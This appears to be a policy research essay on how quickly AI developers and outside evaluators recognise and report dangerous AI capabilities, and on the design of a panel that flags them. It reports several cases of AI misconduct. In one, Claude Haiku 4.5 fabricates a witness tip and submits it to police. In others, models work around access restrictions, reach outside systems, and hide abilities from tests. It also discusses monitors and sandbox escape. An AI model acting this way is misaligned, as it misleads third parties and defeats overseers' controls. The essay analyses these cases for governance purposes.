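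AISI published its own finding on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute's hardest simulated network so far had stronger security than the one from April and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra, at a median cost of $429, and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost of $168. Twelve successes out of twelve imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least 78%.

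AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the "Critical" level. The results are good evidence about the second condition, but they come from only one target, a simulated network. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A member of the public using the released model could not expect the same results.

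The confirmation came 91 days after OpenAI rated the first model. AISI was faster with GPT-6.2 Astra, testing it from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it. But AISI published the result 18 days after the tests ended, when the model had been on sale for about two weeks. OpenAI may have learned the result earlier, but for everyone else it confirmed a warning OpenAI had already given.

Another difficulty is that the test is already too easy. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with a security firm's help, and both models solved it the first time it was used. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI needs a harder test, because one that a model always passes cannot show how much more the model can do. If that takes another five months, developers may release several models in the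 meantime. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks after it announced the rating of GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI wrote the criterion, held the evidence and made the decision. It had a motive to understate the danger, because a delay could have cost it revenue, and a motive to exaggerate it, because some customers will pay for a model that skilled. AISI's result makes both kinds of bias less likely in this case, but outside testing can't do the same for a model that a developer declines to share.

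### AI that speeds up AI research

A company's AI may help it build better AI, which then helps it build still better AI. If this process becomes fast enough, outsiders will have less time to notice a danger and respond. Anthropic's policy therefore includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it.

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's evidence on this question did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were being used. METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

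In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

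From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work.

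On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence included a composite index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, that figure fell to 1.4.

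With that much uncertainty, nobody can say for sure whether Anthropic has passed a factor of two. The answer also depends on whether the threshold covers all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is below the threshold.

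METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" instead of observations of current models. The wording lets Anthropic accept the designation without admitting that its August report was wrong.

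The decision delay was five days counted from METR's report, but at least ten weeks counted from Anthropic's private estimate in August. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, 118 days passed before Anthropic said so. The August date seems fairest, because Anthropic then had an estimate close to two and the authority to act on it. But the company could reasonably have waited for METR, whose staff were already on site.

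Basing the designation on expected progress was a sound choice. Famine analysts have to wait for deaths before they can confirm a famine, and a similar rule for AI would delay any declaration until a company was already progressing dangerously fast. But a forecast is hard to check, especially when most of the evidence for it is secret.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI development would spread the danger the report is about. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and a reader cannot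 tell how much each motive contributed.

METR obtained some protection, in that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. But the hidden evidence often had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine it. A second team's opinion would be most useful in such cases, but no second team can form one from the published report. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

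Making the announcement in a securities filing may also have mattered, because companies can be sued for misleading investors there. A misleading statement in a voluntary safety report usually carries less legal risk. Securities law may therefore have given Anthropic its strongest legal reason to be accurate, although that law protects shareholders and has no rules about dangerous AI.

### A false tip to the police

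At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company had forbidden it to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

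| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Recognising the incident took 72 of the 83 days. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, most of the delay also came before anyone could report the problem. The police did not separate recognition from reporting, and called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They had not noticed the tip themselves, because the department's system had marked it as spam and never passed it to detectives. This prevented any harm to the investigation but also removed the best chance of an outsider discovering the incident.

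The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed together. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories, including cases where Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the incidents involved the websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and withheld most of the organisations' names, partly at their request. It described the effects as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September, in which its models gained access to other organisations' real systems.

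Those descriptions are probably fair, but Anthropic wrote the categories, ranked the severity and chose which cases to include. No outside evaluator had the role that METR had on research speed. The police could confirm the time of the tip and what happened to it, but not how many similar actions Anthropic had missed.

Such incidents are hard to find. For its September assessment, Anthropic scanned 481 million records of its models' work and identified four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, although the models' instructions described it as a simulation. With so few real cases, even a filter that wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000 would produce mostly false alarms, about 4,800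 of them in a search of that size.

Anthropic has since tried to shorten the recognition delay. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor would help with an escape but might not have caught the tip, because the model was meant to be using real web pages.

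A capability threshold would not have caught it either, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and filling in a form requires no dangerous ability. The problem was that the instruction was incomplete and the model made up a witness statement to complete its task.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 the two companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish their own move to those standards in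 the first half of 2027.

Part of the warning was already public. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026).

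The American advice and the companies' statement came three days apart. The time between the discovery and the first call to the government matters more, but it is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly. This is also the case where a delay could have done the most harm.

The secrecy is easy to defend. Security researchers normally tell those who can repair a flaw before they tell everyone else, because publication also informs attackers. Here the repair involves replacing software around the world, which will take far longer than a few days. But a vague warning can also do harm. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks and shops use online. Only people who knew which algorithms were affected could judge the danger.

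The evidence is more independent than one might expect given the secrecy. Two rival companies reached their results separately, and a British agency with its own mathematicians vouched for the discovery, so any exaggeration would have had to get past all three. The warning was also useful without the details, because network operators could learn from it what to do. Readers learned that some cryptography was weaker than they had thought, but not what else a system capable of discovering this might be able to do.

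### Delays that outsiders can measure

| Alarm | Recognition delay | Decision delay | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | Unknown | AISI, the same month |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown, with precautions weeks before the rating | AISI, 91 days after the rating |
| Faster AI research | Disputed | Five days from METR's report, at least ten weeks from Anthropic's own estimate | METR, before the announcement |
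| False police tip | 72 days | Nine days to the police, 11 to the public | Police, for the tip itself |
| Cryptography | Unknown | Unknown | British cybersecurity agency, before the announcement |

An outsider can calculate both delays only for the false tip, the least dangerous of the five. Researchers can usually reconstruct the first weeks of an epidemic from hospital and laboratory records that many people hold. For an AI model, one company holds the equivalent records and decides which dates to publish.

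The developer had the first evidence in every case. Outside bodies still made a difference, most clearly on research speed, where METR's work made the August statement hard to maintain. But METR could do this only because Anthropic had invited it in. The cases in the table are also a biased sample, because they include only dangers that a company chose to disclose.

### Three proposals in Congress

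By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals that would give findings like these legal force, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, allow the government to block dangerous ones and leave stricter state laws in place (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

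| Proposal | Main backer or status | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, in a revised version | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

Schiff's approval requirement would have mattered most for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI finished testing that model before its release but had no power to hold it back. An American regulator with the same results could have refused permission. But a check at release comes too late for some of the other dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses, and a company can use AI to speed up its research without selling that AI.

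The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing these cases. It would give evaluators a legal right to be inside a company, so they would not need an invitation as METR did, though Congress would still have to decide how much they could publish. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could cover a false tip to the police if it harmed someone. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To use that power, the government would need a measure of growth that could withstand a court challenge, and METR's best estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. FSOC lost the MetLife case partly because it had not estimated the damage it feared.

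Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it, which would be about July 2028 if it passed in January 2027. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their proposals.

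## Designing a panel that flags dangerous AI capabilities

Anyone who redrafts the American bills in 2027, or plans an AI panel elsewhere, will have to decide who can raise an alarm, what evidence they can demand and what happens if nobody responds. These details strongly affected how well older mechanisms worked, but AI proposals often leave them for later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, criticizes a framework that OpenAI put to policymakers for describing the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors on which the rest of the framework would depend.

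### Why an "IPCC for AI" would not be an alarm

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) suggested a body modelled on the IPCC that would assess and validate the scientific evidence about AI. Two of the seven authors, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, were running AI companies at the time. The panel would have had no power to designate anything, so it posed little threat to them. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* proposed a broader role, including a "long-term monitoring and early-warning function" that would track which models exist and what they can do.

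A body built like the IPCC could monitor AI capabilities but could hardly warn of dangerous ones in time, since a full assessment takes it six or seven years and governments can delay the schedule. Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed that the UN run a slow process with deep involvement from governments, which would give its conclusions political legitimacy, while a separate body assessed the risks of advanced AI every year.

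Something like this division now exists, and the UN's half has been quicker than one might expect. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the Hugging Face attack about two months after OpenAI disclosed it. The panel found that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, three conditions that researchers had long warned could lead to a loss of control. Two months is fast for a scientific assessment. But alarms need a separate body with different rules, because two months is very slow for an alarm and nobody has to act on the brief.

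### What to flag

A panel can flag an ability that a model already has, an ability that its developer expects soon, or an incident.

Present abilities are the easiest to test. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains commitments in which a company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability in advance, such as the ability to give expert help with weapons of mass destruction. A model that reaches the tripwire must have particular safeguards. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six possible tripwires.

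A good tripwire is hard to write. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes an American early-warning system, drew on interviews with 66 experts. Many of them independently complained that current definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. With a vague definition, a company may report everything to avoid liability, or too little because it doubts that the law will protect it. Vague wording also caused many of the false positives in WHO's notification test.

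People may also change the criterion as a model comes close to meeting it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes conditions for a pause that somebody might have set in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people, and argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them. Nobody made those commitments, and "nearly" is imprecise. But FSOC has rewritten its criterion whenever the presidency changed parties, and Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, so the concern is realistic. A panel should have to give public reasons for any change in its criterion, and the change should not apply to a model already under review.

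A panel that waits until an AI has a dangerous ability may act too late, as happens with the famine thresholds. It can instead flag an ability it expects, much as the asteroid network acts on a 1% chance of impact, provided it states a probability and the flag has only mild consequences. Most of the evidence will have to come from the developer's own plans and internal data.

An incident is the strongest evidence but gives the least warning. California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, according to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. There is also no agreement on what should follow a report. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds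 no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

A panel probably needs all three grounds for flagging a model. If the panel expects a model to develop a dangerous ability, the flag should lead to closer testing. If the model already has the ability, the flag should lead to safeguards, and if an incident has occurred, it should lead to containment. After an incident, the panel should also review any model it has already cleared.

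### Who may start a case

Earlier mechanisms often lost time because one office controlled when the process started. WHO's Director-General convened most emergency committees late, and FSOC's designations committee stopped meeting because nobody had selected a company for it to consider.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would let many kinds of "finder", including developers, contracted evaluators, independent researchers and government testers, report to a central coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", such as the agencies that protect critical infrastructure. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, propose regular government interviews with developers' employees and a telephone hotline with trained staff. In one of their scenarios, employees fear a new model but do not blow the whistle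 because they do not know whom to contact.

If anyone can submit a report, the panel can receive more than it can read, and a company could file a complaint to delay a rival. A secretariat can discard reports that contain no evidence, but its decisions should not be final. A tenth of the panel's members could have the right to open a case over its objection. The panel should also meet every month to decide whether any model needs a review, and record its reasons if none does.

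### Rights to evidence

The weakest option is for the panel to rely on published research and whatever information companies volunteer. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

A panel with a right to request documents does better, though the EU panel has to make its requests through the Commission and learns only what it thinks to ask about. The strongest option is to put evaluators inside the company. Wasil and colleagues would model them on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before a company deploys them, even internally,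 while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The EU's AI Office was seeking expert advice on embedded evaluations in November, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

Resident evaluators may grow too friendly with the developers that host them, so they should rotate. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. A regulator could instead collect the fees and assign the auditors itself.

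A panel also needs a rule for missing evidence. Otherwise, a company could gain by withholding it, as happened with the famine data in Tigray. The panel should be able to count a company's unexplained refusal to provide evidence against the model, and to order the company to keep its records. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require companies to preserve model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and operating data after certain incidents, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

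### The vote and the deadline

WHO's committee on COVID-19 sought consensus, which delayed its decision by a week. The EU panel needs a majority of all 60 members to issue an alert, so an absent expert has the same effect as a vote against. Requiring a majority of those taking part, with a minimum number present, would avoid both problems.

The question put to members also matters. If they are asked whether to raise an alarm, they will weigh politics and economics along with the science, as the committee on Ebola in Kivu did. A panel could instead ask each member how likely the model is to meet the criterion, and take the median answer. If 15 members reply and the law requires a restriction when the median reaches 50%, at least eight must answer 50% or more to trigger it, so this is still a majority vote. But the experts judge only the evidence, and the legislature has decided beforehand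 how much risk to accept. The numbers will be partly guesswork, and a court may distrust them, so members should also give written reasons.

Every case needs a deadline, at which the panel votes on whatever evidence it has, and incidents need a shorter one. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes giving a company 24 hours to notify a government agency after discovering an incident, with phone lines open around the clock. The agency would coordinate containment if necessary. But like WHO's 24-hour rule, this rule would not penalise a company for being slow to look for incidents. After the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the 24 hours would have started only on day 72. The law should therefore also require developers to monitor their models.

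Even a two-day vote may be too slow for an incident in progress. The panel's chair could impose a hold immediately, subject to a vote within 48 hours, much as Tedros declared the 2026 Ebola emergency before his committee met.

### If the deciding authority says nothing

The rules can leave the deciding authority free to ignore a flag, as the European Commission is. They can require it to act or explain why it hasn't, as recipients of European Systemic Risk Board recommendations must. Or they can bring a measure into force automatically if the authority doesn't respond.

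The record supports at least a duty to explain, but an authority can satisfy that duty with a few standard phrases, and some countries defied the European board for years. An automatic measure is harder to evade. For example, if the authority did not answer within seven days, the developer would have to postpone a release for two weeks. The authority could lift the measure at any time by giving reasons, and the company could ask for a hearing. The measure should be short and reversible, because otherwise it would seriously harm a company without a decision by any accountable official.

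Companies have an interest in the opposite rule, under which silence means permission. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

A rule about what happens when a panel stays silent can be useless if the panel's process is secret. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that Donald Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for these reviews. Outsiders therefore did not know which models it covered and could not tell whether the government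 had missed a deadline.

### Graded consequences

A panel with only one level of alert will hesitate to use it, as WHO's committees did over COVID-19 and Kivu. The AI Kill Switch Act has graduated measures, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to throttle a model's capabilities, limit access, suspend operations or shut the model down completely.

The bill's fines are less well graded. A company that defied a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, whatever its size. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from such systems. The maximum daily fine equals about 15 days' revenue for the smallest of these companies, but only about three and a half hours' revenue for one with $50 billion a year. A fine set as a percentage of revenue, as in EU law, would deter the largest developers more effectively.

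Each level needs its own criterion, or the panel will use the middle one as a compromise. A simple version might look like this, with illustrative figures.

| Level | Ground | Measure | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | At least a 10% chance that the model meets the criterion | Release waits while the panel tests further | 30 days |
| Restrict | At least a 50% chance | Only approved users get access, and the weights stay secret | 90 days |
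| Halt | An incident in progress, or restrictions that have failed | Nobody uses the model, including the company | 14 days |

Some consequences of a flag need not fall on the developer. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests that a government could test similar models for the same ability, use the model to find and repair weaknesses in infrastructure, or ask companies that make DNA to screen orders more carefully. Companies have little reason to fight these steps in court, so the steps can start early.

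Somebody also has to prepare the response. Chatham House, a British research institute, expects that improvising the whole response would be too slow in an AI crisis, and recommends tools for specific situations that are ready for governments to use. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) called China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how a Chinese standards committee has adapted the country's general emergency system to AI, with phases for preparedness, early warning, response and recovery. A written plan may still fail in a real crisis, so Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills, like the one Uganda held before Ebola arrived in 2019.

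### Dissent, expiry and scoring

Publishing dissent worked well for WHO's mpox committee and for FSOC, though it gave MetLife's lawyers useful material. An AI panel could immediately publish the number of votes on each side and publish the reasons after a delay, with dangerous technical details removed. Withholding the members' names would protect them from lobbying but make it harder to check them for bias. Publishing the names after a year or so is a reasonable compromise.

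Flags should expire unless the panel renews them on fresh evidence. Otherwise they can last for years, as the polio emergency has. An expiry date gives a developer a reason to stall, so the countdown should pause while a request for evidence is outstanding. There may be grounds for relaxing a restriction because better safeguards have made the model less dangerous, or because rival models have caught up and restricting this one achieves less. The panel has to distinguish between these reasons at renewal, because in the second case the danger has grown.

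A panel's accuracy may be easier to score for AI than for epidemics, because a restricted model still exists after the decision. The panel can store a copy securely and test it again a year later with better methods. It should also store and retest some of the models it cleared, since that is the only systematic way to find dangerous capabilities it missed.

Real cases are too rare to measure how reliably a panel catches dangerous models. A screen would have to catch 59 dangerous models in a row to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of such models. At two a year, that would take about 30 years. The panel could instead test its screens on models researchers have deliberately trained to have a dangerous ability, including some trained to conceal it. Even a perfect score would show only that the screen catches the kinds of danger the researchers thought of.

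### How far the comparison with older alarms holds

Most of these lessons come from epidemics, banks and famines, and AI differs from them in ways that could make the lessons misleading.

**Developers hold the evidence.** This is the difficulty most familiar from other fields. WHO's committee on COVID-19 depended on data from China, and the formula for global banks uses figures that the banks report. Independent testing is easier for AI than for famine, because a company can give several testers identical copies of a model. But each copy adds a risk of theft, and Wasil and colleagues warn that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could seriously undermine the government's ability to respond. Testers could work on the company's own computers instead, but this would make them somewhat less independent.

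**Models may recognise that they are being tested.** RAND warns that models may behave differently in test environments, and in the loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the evaluators do not believe they could tell if the model were lying. Banks similarly trim their derivatives at the end of December, when regulators measure them. Regulators can find the contracts again in January, but a hidden ability leaves no such trace in a model's score. The remedy for banks is to average over the whole year, and a panel could likewise examine records of a model's ordinary work as well as its test results. A test that finds no dangerous ability should also count for less than one that does, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one.

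**Nobody can recall released weights.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the Carnegie Endowment points out that anyone who has them may be able to undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. CFCs posed a comparable problem. Governments could not remove the chemicals already in the atmosphere, so they restricted production. A panel therefore has to finish its review before the developer publishes the weights. The Commission's power to recall a model would work on one that runs only on a company's computers, but it could not retrieve copies from people's hard drives. After publication, the panel can still warn defenders, and its flag should go mainly to them.

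**A flag may advertise a capability.** A public warning that a model can break into banks also shows criminals which model to steal. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* says defenders have time only if malicious actors do not know about the ability or have no access to a model that has it. Financial regulators face a similar problem, because a public warning about a weak bank can start a run on it. The European Systemic Risk Board can therefore keep its warnings confidential, and an AI panel could also warn defenders first. But an authority can suppress a secret flag, so the panel should publish how many flags are open and how long they have been open, even if it names no model.

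**AI advances faster than most panels work.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. A panel can still respond to a fast-moving threat. Ebola in Ituri spread faster than AI companies release models, yet WHO declared an emergency two days after confirmation because it had a standing procedure and a reliable laboratory test. An AI panel can copy the procedure, but its tests will go out of date. Cheaper computing will also let more developers build models with an ability that only one developer's models have today, so the panel will have to screen more models for each danger.

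### Screening 40 models a year

Suppose a panel examines 40 models a year, of which two are dangerous. A quick first screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. A slower second review, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, examines only the models the first screen flags.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Flagged by the first screen | 1.9 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
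| Still flagged after the second review | 1.71 | 0.38 | 2.09 |

After the first screen, only 20% of the flags are right, which is enough for a "watch" on the ladder above. After the second, about 82% are right (1.71 ÷ 2.09), which is enough to restrict a model. Together, the two stages miss 0.29 dangerous models a year, or about one every three and a half years. The second review removes 95% of the false alarms but adds to the misses, because it can wrongly clear a dangerous model that the first screen flagged.

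The calculation assumes that the stages make their mistakes independently. In practice the second reviewers may use the same tests as the first, or read the first result before they begin. The second review would wrongly flag 5% of the 38 harmless models, or 1.9, if it were applied to all of them. If the first screen also wrongly flagged all of these, the panel would raise 1.9 false alarms a year instead of 0.38, and only 47% of its flags would be right. The second review would still have a specificity of 95% when measured separately, so its published accuracy would not reveal the problem.

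Concealment does more damage. Suppose one of the two dangerous models recognises tests and hides its ability, so that each stage has a 20% chance of catching it. If the other errors are again independent, the panel misses 1.1 dangerous models a year, almost four times as many as before. Yet 70% of its flags are still right, so its visible record would be nearly as good.

A better second review would barely help. Even if reviewers caught 90% of hidden abilities by studying operating records and interviewing staff, the panel would still miss almost one dangerous model a year, because the first screen would already have cleared most of the models with hidden abilities. The panel needs other routes into the second review, which is the strongest argument for letting many people start a case. If reports from employees, outside researchers and incidents brought in half of the models with hidden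 abilities that the first screen had cleared, the number missed would fall to about 0.6 a year.

### A timetable

The dates below combine the two stages with the seven-day limit for the deciding authority.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits the model, its test results and its records |
| 7 | The first screen ends |
| 28 | The second review ends |
| 31 | The panel votes |
| 38 | The authority decides, or the automatic measure takes effect |

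About three-quarters of the models would be cleared after a week. The main drawback for developers is that around seven harmless models a year would wait four weeks. The US government's 30-day limit would leave only two days for the vote and the decision, so the panel would have to shorten the second review or ask for more time.

The whole process takes about half of the 11 weeks between the rating of GPT-6 Astra and the launch of its successor. The EU's procedure could easily take nine weeks if the panel had to request documents first, leaving two weeks before the next model. METR's work at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, so the next model would already be out when a review that deep finished. Evaluators who are already inside a company can start during training, so three weeks for the second review is more realistic with them.

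The panel also needs spare capacity. At 9.5 reviews a year of three weeks each, a single team would be busy for a little over half the year. If flagged models arrive at random, there is about a 42% chance that another will arrive during a given review. The second developer would then have to wait, or the reviewers would have to hurry. Two teams would usually avoid this, and each could check the other's work when both were free.

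These dates count from the day the developer submits the model. That should happen before employees start to use it, because a company can use a model for research, or lose control of it, months before selling it. Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is the 18-month wait for most of its measures, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. A new panel will need those 18 months to build its tests. AISI's hardest simulated network alone took five months to build, roughly twice the interval between the two Astra models.
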